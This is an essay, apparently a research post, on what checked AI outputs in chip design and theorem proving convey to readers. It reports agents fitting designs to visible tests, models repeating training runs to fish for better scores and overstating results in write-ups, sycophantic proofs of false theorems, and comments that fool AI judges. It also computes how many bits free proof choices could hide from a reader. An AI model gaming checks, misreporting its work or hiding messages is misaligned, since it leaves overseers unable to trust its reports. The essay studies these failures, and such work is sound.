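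They also objected to the weights. Chips made with older processes run into congestion at different densities, so the weights that suit Google's chips may not suit them. Google engineers had advised retuning the weights before the test, but Goldie and colleagues say Cheng's team did not. Part of the dispute is therefore about which priorities a fair test should use.

Cheng and colleagues have since revised their study to answer most of these points. They used Google's pre-trained model, ran the training for longer, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. Simulated annealing still had the lowest cost in six of nine cases, and versions of AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. On one large design, the pre-trained AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing. But it met timing targets better than annealing in six of the nine cases, so the ranking again depends on which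 measure matters most.

The revised study also casts doubt on the cost as a measure of layout quality. On the design in the table above, a human expert's layout had a cost of 1.469, far worse than either automated layout. Yet after routing, it had shorter wires, lower power and better timing than AlphaChip's. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts of another design, the rank correlation between cost and final wirelength was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between cost and each of the two timing measures was below 0.1. These 30 layouts all had low costs, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar criticism of the first study by pointing out that machine learning often succeeds with a target that is only weakly related to the real goal.

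Google's best evidence for AlphaChip comes from its own chips. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks, Google's engineers ranked AlphaChip's layouts first more often than those of human experts or commercial software. Google then used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because the designs are secret. On public designs, the evidence that AlphaChip beats older methods is weak. It may still be better on the chips Google built it for.

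### What AI agents optimise

AI agents now change how a processor works as well as where its parts go. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve an open-source processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. At first, the score was the number of instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. One design raised this by 74%, but its slowest chain of logic became 2.5 times as long, so the clock had to run at 40% of its original speed. That design would run programs about 30% more slowly than the original.

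About half of this delay came from a change that let a memory request and its reply happen within a single cycle. The change reduced the number of cycles but made each one longer, which Cui and colleagues call a classic mistake. The researchers then changed the score to the actual time per instruction. The agents abandoned that design, built on another one and eventually produced a processor 2.34 times as fast as the original.

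Even with the better score, the agents saw timing estimates only for an old, openly documented 130-nanometre process, because confidentiality agreements protect the details of modern ones. When Cui and colleagues tried the new processor on a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest chain of logic was 14% longer than the original's. The new processor should still be roughly 1.6 times faster there, but the agents' work on clock speed did not carry over.

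The choice of test programs matters as much as the choice of score, because whoever picks the programs decides whose work the chip will speed up. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that designs rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The system started from Mockingjay, a human-designed rule that does very well on a standard set of test programs. On recordings of programs from Google's data centres, however, Mockingjay made the simulated processor 9.5% slower than the simple rule of discarding whatever has gone unused for longest. After optimising on Google's recordings, the AI found a rule that made the processor 8.2% faster than the simple rule did.

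*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that an agent that can see the tests may fit the circuit to them instead of implementing the intended behaviour, and that existing benchmarks generally cannot detect this. It recommends keeping the final tests hidden. Hidden tests make such cheating harder but do not help when a requirement is missing from every test.

### Spectre

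In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a set of security flaws that affected Intel, AMD and ARM processors in billions of devices. Spectre exploits differences in how long operations take. A processor's instruction-set specification defines what each instruction does to stored values but not how long it takes, so a processor can compute correct answers and still be vulnerable.

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, explain the problem with two lines of code:

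```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a safety check that stops the program from reading past the end of a list. An attacker can get around it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of x, so that the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies an x that is too large and points to a secret byte elsewhere in memory.
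3. The processor has to wait for the list's length to arrive from slow memory. To save time, it guesses that the check will succeed and runs the second line. It reads the secret byte, k, and then reads position 256 × k of the second list.
4. The length arrives, and the processor discovers its mistake and discards the results. But the data from position 256 × k is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible positions. The fast one reveals k.

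Kocher and colleagues repeated this to read the entire memory of a test program, including its secrets. They also showed that code on a web page could read data from the browser running it. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undoes their official effects. A checker that compared only those effects with the specification would still return 1.

Krishna and colleagues' agent used a test of this kind, which compares stored values and memory accesses with Spike's. Similarly, the score in Cui and colleagues' experiment rewarded speed and had no term for what timing might reveal.

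Kocher and colleagues called for instruction-set specifications to define what information a processor may leak. Engineers could then check processors against that definition, but somebody first has to notice that timing matters to users. Human designers knew that users want their passwords kept secret and still missed the flaw for years, so a good model of people would not have been enough to notice it.

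### When chip design requires a human model

An AI system needs no information about people to minimise an objective function with fixed weights or to meet a fixed limit, such as 1.5 cycles per instruction. The same is true of a prover that receives a finished theorem statement.

A chip-design system asked to "find the best trade-off for users" needs a human model, although a fairly narrow one may be enough. Someone buying a phone may prefer longer battery life to more speed, while a company running a data centre may want the most computing for the money it spends on electricity. To choose between two layouts, the system would have to predict who will use the chip, which programs they will run and what they would give up for better performance.

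Some instructions fall between these two. Cui and colleagues told their agents to keep the processor's parts to a reasonable size and to justify any change by comparing it with commercial processors. The agents had to know what human engineers usually build, but not how anyone would react to the result.

A company can avoid giving the AI a vague request by studying its customers and turning what it learns into weights, limits and test programs. The people who do this work, rather than the AI, then need the human model. Krishna and colleagues expect chip design to move in this direction, with agents doing most of the engineering while experts set objectives based on what they believe will succeed in the market.

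## What a formal task tells the system about people

A system that doesn't need a model of humans for its work might still acquire one, because people write formal tasks and leave traces of themselves in them. These traces matter little for today's leading provers, because the language models underlying them learn about people from human writing before they see any formal task. They matter more for the kind of system that Kumar and Garrabrant, and Hubinger, had in mind, which would learn only from technical problems.

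### What reaches the system

The toy theorem `exists_sq_four` is named in abbreviated English, and its variable is n because mathematicians usually call a natural number n. Lean would accept the same proof if the theorem were called `t1` and the variable x. A reader can learn much more from comments, such as who posed a problem or what a circuit is for.

Removing names and comments from a formal task doesn't hide which problems people chose. There are infinitely many true statements about numbers, and people consider very few of them worth proving. A system that received thousands of theorems could learn which kinds people ask about. If the theorems came in textbook order, it could also learn which ones people find hard. In chip design, the test programs show what people use computers for, and a strict power limit suggests that the chip is for a battery-powered device.

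In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. They call this the problem of implicit human models. A city's transit system is hard to specify without modelling its passengers. An abstract puzzle reveals less, but it still contains information about its designer, especially if it encodes a more human problem. One example would be a scheduling puzzle with a seven-day cycle and an eight-hour limit per shift, even if the workers were labelled x₁ to x₅₀.

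Most provers also receive a library, which reveals more about people than a single theorem does. In standard systems of logic, any proof that uses lemmas can be rewritten without them, though it often becomes much longer. The lemmas in Mathlib are therefore partly a record of what its contributors found worth stating and reusing.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how distinctive Mathlib's conventions are by training a simple statistical model on Mathlib to predict each token, a word or symbol, from the previous four. The model needed 5.15 bits per token to encode Mathlib text left out of its training data, and 7.00 bits per token for a library of proofs written by OpenAI's systems. Names accounted for 76% of the difference.

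This mostly measures how closely a text matches the Mathlib community's house style, which the model had learned, rather than whether a person wrote it. Research projects written by people needed 6.67 bits, nearly as many as OpenAI's library, while the parts of those projects intended for Mathlib needed 5.15. *Lean Census* (2026) supports this, since one-off proofs by Mathlib's own community are structured much like AI-generated ones.

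A system might also see its own code, for example if it helps to verify AI software. The comments, time limits and training program in that code would show what its engineers wanted and worried about. A prover that receives only theorems would never see this code.

A system could learn a lot from all this about mathematicians' tastes and habits. Predicting how a particular reader would respond to a misleading argument is much harder, and a list of theorems contains very little evidence about how they would respond.

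### Identifying an author without names

Ordinary program code can reveal who wrote it. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave language models one labelled sample from each of 500 C++ programmers and asked who had written another piece of code. The candidates didn't all fit in a single prompt, so the models compared them in small groups and the winners went on to the next round. The models chose the right programmer up to 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Among 686 Java programmers, their accuracy reached 68.7%. The samples came from public projects with a single contributor, so shared subject matter may have helped the models as well as style.

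Code can reveal who wrote it even after names are removed. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* describes a classifier that identified 59 Python programmers from their competition entries with 68% accuracy. After a program stripped out the entries' spacing and comments and shortened names, accuracy fell to 50%, still far above the 1.7% expected from guessing.

A language model can sometimes work out the missing names too. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three models on 175,864 pieces of code whose names a program had disguised. The models recovered suitable names best when they could see the surrounding code and the functions directly connected to it by calls. Someone who renames everything in a specification but leaves its structure unchanged may therefore hide less than they expect.

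These results do not apply directly to a prover that sees only formal tasks. The classifiers had labelled samples to compare, whereas a prover without them might at most infer that two tasks probably came from the same person. Aryal compared groups of Lean projects rather than individual authors, so it is also unclear how well a Lean proof identifies its author.

### The Obfuscated Natural Number Game

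If provers rely on meaningful names, removing them should make proofs harder to find. Li (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* with the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that Kevin Buzzard helped create. Players start from basic axioms about whole numbers and prove facts about operations such as addition and multiplication, using only what they have already proved.

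Li replaced the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with random characters. The two rules that define addition show what this does. The strings in the second version are made up for illustration:

```
add a zero = a
add a (succ b) = succ (add a b)

xQm a pL7 = a
xQm a (w9k b) = w9k (xQm a b)
```

Here `succ b` means the number after b. The second version has the same logical structure, so renaming turns a proof in one into a proof in the other.

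The amount of disguise depended on a noise level λ between 0 and 1. Li's program replaced each character with probability

P = λ^2.5

and also inserted and deleted some characters at lower rates. At λ = 0.4, this changes about 10% of characters, so many names are still readable. At λ = 1 it changes all of them. Li tested five models on 68 problems at six noise levels, with five attempts each time, which makes 10,200 attempts. The models had to write a plan in ordinary language and then a Lean proof, which Lean checked.

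Every model took significantly longer on the disguised problems, but only two had a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The p-value in the table is the probability of differences at least this large if the noise had no effect. Li counted values below 0.05 as significant.

| Model | Type | p-value for accuracy | Significant change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.0242 | Yes, a drop |
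| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | Yes, a drop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.1573 | No |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.0863 | No |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover | 0.3077 | No |

Li concludes that the general models relied on the meaning of names, while the reasoning models could work from structure alone. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker. A result that misses the threshold does not show that accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-5's result came fairly close to the threshold.

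Li attributes the slowdown to the extra work of reconstructing an unfamiliar theory. Part of it may arise because language models process text in chunks, and a random string usually takes more chunks than a common English word, so even an identical proof would take longer to read and write. Partly disguised names sometimes did more harm than fully random ones. Li suggests this is because the remaining fragments were distracting.

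The disguise was also incomplete, because a model could still recognise the structure of ordinary arithmetic. Li found no case, though, in which a model explicitly translated the strings back. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Surface features other than names also affect whether a model solves a problem. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote 488 competition problems in logically equivalent ways, for example by reordering terms. With eight attempts per problem, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the originals in one half of the collection but only 71.1% of the rewritten versions. In the other half, the drop was 2 points. Olejniczak and colleagues think the drop was larger in the first half because developers had used those problems when choosing between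 versions of the model. For some other problems, rewriting took the model from no successes in 64 attempts to 16 in 16.

Both experiments show that some provers depend on the way people usually write mathematics, but they do not measure what a prover has learned about human psychology. The name `add` helps because provers associate it with facts about addition, which are not facts about what anyone believes or wants. Replacing `add` with `xQm` also changes only the input, not what GPT-5 has learned about people.

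### Where today's provers come from

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes two main ways to build a prover. Developers can train a language model further by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, as with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Or they can give a general-purpose model access to Lean without further training. One such system, Numina-Lean-Agent, is Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code with extra Lean tools.

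The strongest results come from models of this kind. OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the company used a group of agents running on a successor to GPT-6 Astra, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Even the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 belongs to a general family of models, Mistral Small 4, and accepts images as well as text, according to *Mistral AI lance Leanstral 1.5*.

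The leading provers all have rich models of people already, because they were first trained to predict human writing, which involves predicting what people know, how they argue and what they are likely to say next. There is no particular reason for later training on proofs to remove this knowledge. A prover without a model of people is still only a design proposal.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a small system that starts with random weights and the axioms of one area of mathematics. Minimo invents statements, which it aims to make hard but still provable for it, then tries to prove them and learns from the results. When a search fails, it has usually proved something else along the way, so it also learns from that result as if it had been the goal. Minimo improved in logic, arithmetic and group theory. It also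 got better at proving human-written theorems it had never trained on, including some from the Natural Number Game.

Minimo receives no names, comments or problems from people during training, though people did choose the axioms. Poesia and colleagues also point to AlphaGeometry, which trained on hundreds of millions of computer-generated problems and reached olympiad level. It depended on a solver built for geometry, so its success does not show that the method would work across mathematics.

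Developers use human text because formal mathematics is scarce. In 2024, one of the largest collections of formal proofs was about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of Python code on GitHub. The 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof are probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI-written proofs could make up for the shortage, but those written by a language model may carry human conventions into the new system.

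### Hiding information about people

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether developers should deliberately hide information about people from an AI that learns from human feedback to answer questions. Such a system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a human would say, which could earn just as much reward. Predicting the human's answer is easier to learn if the system already has a human model that it can reuse. Without one, it might learn to answer honestly instead.

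Christiano doubted that this would work. Some information seems bound to leak, because anything people make is evidence of how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought a moderate leak might be fine, but it would make him uncomfortable. Training on human answers also reveals how people see the world, no matter what else the developers hide. A prover avoids this second problem if its reward comes only from the checker and no feedback from its readers reaches it.

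His broader worry also applies to provers. Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails once an attacker works out how the system operates. Hiding human nature from an AI is similar, because safety then depends on the AI not working out how people think, even as it gets better at inference. If it does work this out, engineers cannot change the facts it has learned the way they would change a stolen password.

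It would also be hard to test whether the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second AI to extract facts about people from the prover's internal states, but if the second AI already had those facts, its answers wouldn't show whether the prover had them too. If the hidden fact were a secret number, developers could repeat the test with new numbers, but there is only one human species to test with. They could give the second AI very little time to learn, but then it might miss information that the prover stored in an obscure form.

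Christiano preferred methods that would remain safe even if the AI understood people well, and said he might return to hiding information if those methods failed.

Hiding information about people from a system can help even if some of it leaks through. If a good model of human psychology makes manipulation easier, as Kumar and Garrabrant argue, a system with a poor model would have more difficulty manipulating people and would make more mistakes. Identifying one programmer out of 500 takes only about nine bits of information, but knowing which false claim that programmer would believe takes far more.

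A system that knows little else can also learn less from the same clue. A language model can connect a theorem called `erdos_124` with Paul Erdős, his collaborators and the argument over what he meant, but for a system like Minimo, the name would be a string of characters that recurs in other problems.

I find this reply convincing for a prover of limited ability that has never seen human text. It gets weaker as the prover improves, because a better learner can infer more from the same traces. Nobody knows how quickly it would weaken. It offers almost no reassurance about current provers, because their developers would have to remove knowledge the systems already have.

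## What a checked output can still convey to its reader

Most specifications allow many outputs, and the AI system, not the checker, chooses among them. The system may also add comments, names and summaries, which the checker ignores. A prover that never returns a wrong proof can therefore still give people false beliefs about what it has proved or why the result matters.

Readers often fail to filter this material. In experiments, members of the public seemed largely unable to tell an AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, and AI judges accepted more wrong programs when a comment called them correct. Researchers know much less about how mathematicians and engineers react to the text around a checked result.

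### How much a choice can carry

Suppose a theorem says that 4 is the square of some integer. Both 2 and −2 work, so the checker accepts a proof that uses either. If the prover and a reader have agreed that 2 means "yes" and −2 means "no", the prover can use this one-bit choice to answer a question that has nothing to do with squares.

If a checker would accept N different outputs, the choice between them can carry up to

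log₂ N bits.

Each free choice multiplies the number of accepted outputs, so the bits from independent choices add together. A long proof has many places where either of two options would work, such as which half of an "if and only if" to prove first, or whether to call a variable m or n. With 200 independent choices like these, there are 2^200 accepted proofs, and picking one can carry 200 bits. Comments can carry much more, since each character can be any of the 128 in ASCII and so can carry 7 bits.

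| What the reader receives | Possible versions | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Only "accepted" or "rejected" | 2 | 1 bit |
| A proof with 200 free two-way choices | 2^200 | 200 bits |
| 1,000 characters of comment | 128^1000 = 2^7000 | 7,000 bits |

Circuits offer the same freedom. An AND gate gives the same output when its two inputs are swapped, so a design file with 1,000 AND gates can carry 1,000 bits in the order of their inputs alone.

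These figures are upper limits. A system reaches log₂ N only if it uses all N outputs equally often. If it picks 2 over −2 99 times out of 100, the choice carries about 0.08 bits on average. English is also predictable. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that it carries roughly one bit per letter, so 1,000 characters of ordinary prose carry closer to 1,000 bits than 7,000.

The number of bits in a message is a poor guide to its effect. A single "yes" might settle whether a company manufactures a chip, while seven thousand bits of noise will not persuade anyone. A message hidden in the order of a proof's steps reaches only a reader who knows the code, so a comment, which needs no code, is a more practical way to influence a person. Still, a long proof has considerable room for hidden messages. If the Riemann hypothesis proof had one free two-way choice in every 100 of its 17 million lines, those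 choices could carry 170,000 bits, enough for about 24,000 characters of text. There is no evidence that they carry any message.

AI systems do use this freedom in the ordinary sense of finding their own proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports 371 AI proofs that an AI judge classed as taking a different approach from the human proof of the same statement. People also care which proof they get. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares only correct and complete proofs and scores them on other qualities.

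### What the checker ignores

The toy theorem from earlier could arrive like this:

```
-- Proves the key step towards the Riemann hypothesis.
theorem riemann_key_step :
    ∃ n : Nat, n ^ 2 = 4 :=
  ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

Lean skips everything after the two dashes and treats the name as a label. The proof is correct, so the checker returns 1, even though the comment and the name are false. This example would fool nobody, because the whole theorem fits on one line. In a project with hundreds of definitions, a reader has to rely on names and comments to navigate.

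Even the theorem statement can mislead a reader. The Lean community's guide points out that users can override Lean's definitions of the natural numbers or of basic operations on them, so a line of code can look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something quite different.

An explanation in English may be wrong even when the formal proof next to it is right. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes this problem in a system that uses Lean to find errors in written proofs. Suppose a written proof derives b from a, and then c from b. A strong prover may find its own route from a to c, and Lean will then confirm that c follows from a even if one or both of the written steps are invalid. A mathematician who studies the written proof could then learn a method that does not work.

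Claims about importance are even further from what a checker tests. When the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124, Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but not that it proved the version of the problem that had interested mathematicians. A chip-design agent may also explain why each of its changes is safe. Such an explanation can be true and still leave out what matters, just as the designers' case for speculative execution left out a serious security risk before Spectre was discovered.

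People can formalize some of these claims and check them too. For example, if the output includes a comment that a lemma also holds for complex numbers, someone can state that in Lean and ask for a proof. But nobody has a formal specification for "important", "new" or "safe to build on".

### Removing comments before judging

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. An AI judge decides whether each Lean statement matches the paper's meaning. The agents that write the Lean code also write comments in it, which could mislead or bias the judge. For example, the judge might rely on a comment instead of reading the definition below it. A tool called the Hint Cleaner therefore deletes the comments before the judge sees the code.

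The judge then makes four separate checks. In two of them, an agent translates the bare Lean code back into English, and the system compares the result with the original statement. In the other two, a model compares the code with the original directly. Each pair uses two different models, because a model may be bad at spotting its own mistakes. A final agent reviews every discrepancy, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the Lean translation.

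The best evidence that comments sway AI judges comes from ordinary programming. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They removed all the comments and asked six language models whether each program was correct, then inserted a comment that read "correct code" and asked again. The comment reduced the share of incorrect Python programs that GPT-4o recognised from 63.1% to 51%, and the share of incorrect Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised from 84.8% to 65.5%.

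Comments could also make judges reject correct code. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8% when a comment misdescribed the task. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the biases. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a later audit of AI code judges, adds that a judge may mistake a long explanation for rigour.

These six models are old, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But the experiment shows why deleting comments is a sensible precaution, because it works without anyone having to decide which comments are misleading. It leaves names in place, though, and hiding those may make judges worse at spotting errors. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 66.7% of the incorrect C++ programs, down from 79.3%.

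### A false proof with blue check marks

A reader who ignores every comment still has to trust the display that reports the checker's verdict. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed how that display could mislead in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The theorem has a famously long proof, and Anthropic's formal version takes 13 million lines of Lean. The company's screenshot showed a proof of a few lines that made no mathematical sense, beside two blue check marks, the sign that Lean has accepted a theorem.

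Lean can do a calculation within its logic or run it as compiled code. A bug made the two methods give different answers to the same calculation, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

The proof relied on an extra assumption, that the compiled code gives correct answers, and Lean's kernel correctly confirmed that the theorem followed from it. The check marks did not show this assumption, but a reader could find it by using Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms, and this list had a fourth, which showed that the proof depended on compiled code. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report.

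The check marks guarantee less than many readers would assume. According to the Lean reference manual, they mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. They appear even if an imported theorem's proof is unfinished.

The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. This is a rule about how carefully to check them, and it does not require anyone to work out what the AI intended. For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

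1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file, without a proof.
2. The AI system submits its own file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. The tool confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use.
4. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels check the proof.
5. The tool rejects the proof if it uses an axiom that is not on the permitted list.

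The last step would stop the false Fermat proof, and the third would catch a prover that had redefined the natural numbers. But the manual lists a "misleading presentation of the theorem statement" in the trusted file among the remaining risks, so the check still depends on one person writing the right statement and another understanding it.

### Research write-ups that overstate their results

AI systems already produce correct numbers with misleading text around them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch compared their results with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

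Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Yet both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a better score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

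The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, and did not disclose this. Although the first two write-ups were not directly untrue, as Owen and Bye note, they left out the facts a reader would most want to know.

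Epoch's researchers noticed all this by examining the submissions closely, and they conclude that a person would have to check everything such a system produces. A program could have confirmed each reported score, but it could not have shown that the score was the luckiest of many attempts unless the specification had included the number of attempts.

### Wrong proofs that graders accept

In studies of proofs written in ordinary language, judges have only the text and no formal checker. The most thorough of these studies, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), gave five AI models 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight people with doctoral training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven AI judges graded the same ones. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

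The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Its scores were up to 0.36 higher than the experts' on average, and those of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, were up to 0.18 higher. Gonzalez and colleagues observed that some judges rewarded persuasive language unsupported by a sound argument.

Smaller studies support this. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level results that an AI judge had called correct, and agreed with 67% to 83% of the verdicts, depending on the model. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 proofs whose scores differed most and found that in 80% of them, polished presentation hid a fundamental logical error.

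Judges can also reject a correct proof because it is not the one they expected. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, an AI judge marked three proofs as incomplete because the human version covered an extra case. Two experts found that the proofs established exactly what the statement required. The choice between accepted outputs can therefore change a reader's verdict even when it conveys no message.

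Formal evidence helps a model judge proofs. GPT-5.4 alone gave exactly the right verdict, including the location of the first error, for 72.3% of olympiad proofs and 75% of university-level ones. With Wang and colleagues' system, which uses Lean to check individual steps, those figures rose to 81.4% and 84.5%.

All these studies treat expert judgement as the standard of correctness, so they cannot measure how often experts are fooled. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) comes closer. Partway through the project, its human graders began to see AI-written summaries of the proofs. To check whether the summaries swayed the graders, the researchers compared how often they agreed with the summarizing AI before and after the change. The same comparison would work in any project where people read an AI's description of a formal proof.

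### Persuasion experiments

The largest experiments on how AI-written text changes people's minds are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

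Facts and evidence were most persuasive. Models told to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But responses with more information were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was asked to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

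Telling a model about the person it was talking to made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. This matters for the case against human models because it suggests that a system can be persuasive without knowing much about its particular reader. However, all 19 models were trained on human writing, so the experiments cannot show how persuasive a system would be if it knew nothing about people in general.

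Comments and summaries are more like a leaflet than a conversation because the reader can't reply. This weakens their persuasive effect but leaves much of it. In one study, some participants only read a 200-word message by an AI. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than these messages for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points.

The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and the AI 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages sent at human speed, its lead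 over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a typical AI conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

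We can infer little about technical readers from the sizes of these effects. The participants were answering surveys about issues on which reasonable people disagree, and the AI was told to persuade them. An engineer reading a design note can test its claims, and usually has a reason to. Knowledge seems to offer a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more, though even the more knowledgeable group were members of the public rather than specialists.

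The mechanism probably carries over to some extent. A long report on any subject can contain more claims than a reader has time to check, and the mathematics graders had trouble with fluent text too. The mechanism should matter least for the theorem itself, where the checker replaces the reader's judgement, and most for claims about novelty, importance and safety. The effect also has no time to fade when people make a decision soon after reading, such as whether to approve a design.

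Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned an answer, the model often defended it with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and did not change its conclusion. The study classified the model's replies, so it is better evidence of the pressure on readers than of how many gave in. An AI assistant that explains a Lean file can respond to questions in the same way, although the file itself cannot.

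### Accident, trained habit and intent

A misleading comment can be an accident. An AI agent might write an accurate comment, later change the definition below it and forget to update the comment. Nothing in the system favoured the false version, and a similar slip could just as easily have made the result look worse.

A trained habit is more systematic. Training can reinforce a way of writing that tends to mislead, without the system working out what any reader will believe. Training on human approval is one obvious source of such habits. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that on BrokenMath, a set of theorems that researchers had altered to make them false, the strongest model tested still wrote a "proof" about 29% of the time. The researchers describe this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. A formal checker would reject these proofs, but the same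 habit could make a summary too confident about a correct one. GPT-4's replies to the consultants may also come from a habit, since the researchers in that study attribute them to training that aims to make the model engaging.

A system misleads intentionally if it chooses its words because it predicts they will give the reader a false belief that serves one of the system's goals. This requires a model of the human reader, at least of what the reader knows and will check. Misleading by accident requires no such model, and misleading out of habit requires none at the moment of writing, though people's reactions may have shaped the habit during training.

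Telling these apart is hard even with access to a model's reasoning. Fable 5's remark about fishing for better results shows that it knew the repeated runs would inflate its score, but not that it planned what Epoch's researchers would believe. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", but that wording doesn't explain why the model did these things either.

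One useful test would be to tell a model that an expert will rerun every experiment. If its summary then becomes more modest, the model is adjusting to its reader. If not, habit is the likelier explanation. The distinction matters for prevention because developers can train a habit away, but the same training might lead a model that predicts its readers to mislead them only where they will not look. The cause matters less to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is proved, since deleting the comments and listing the axioms work equally well in either case.

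### Beliefs that nobody specified

Such accidents are examples of what AI safety researchers call "side effects", which are changes that a system causes because its objective did not rule them out, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea to changes in what someone knows or believes that were not explicitly part of the system's objective.

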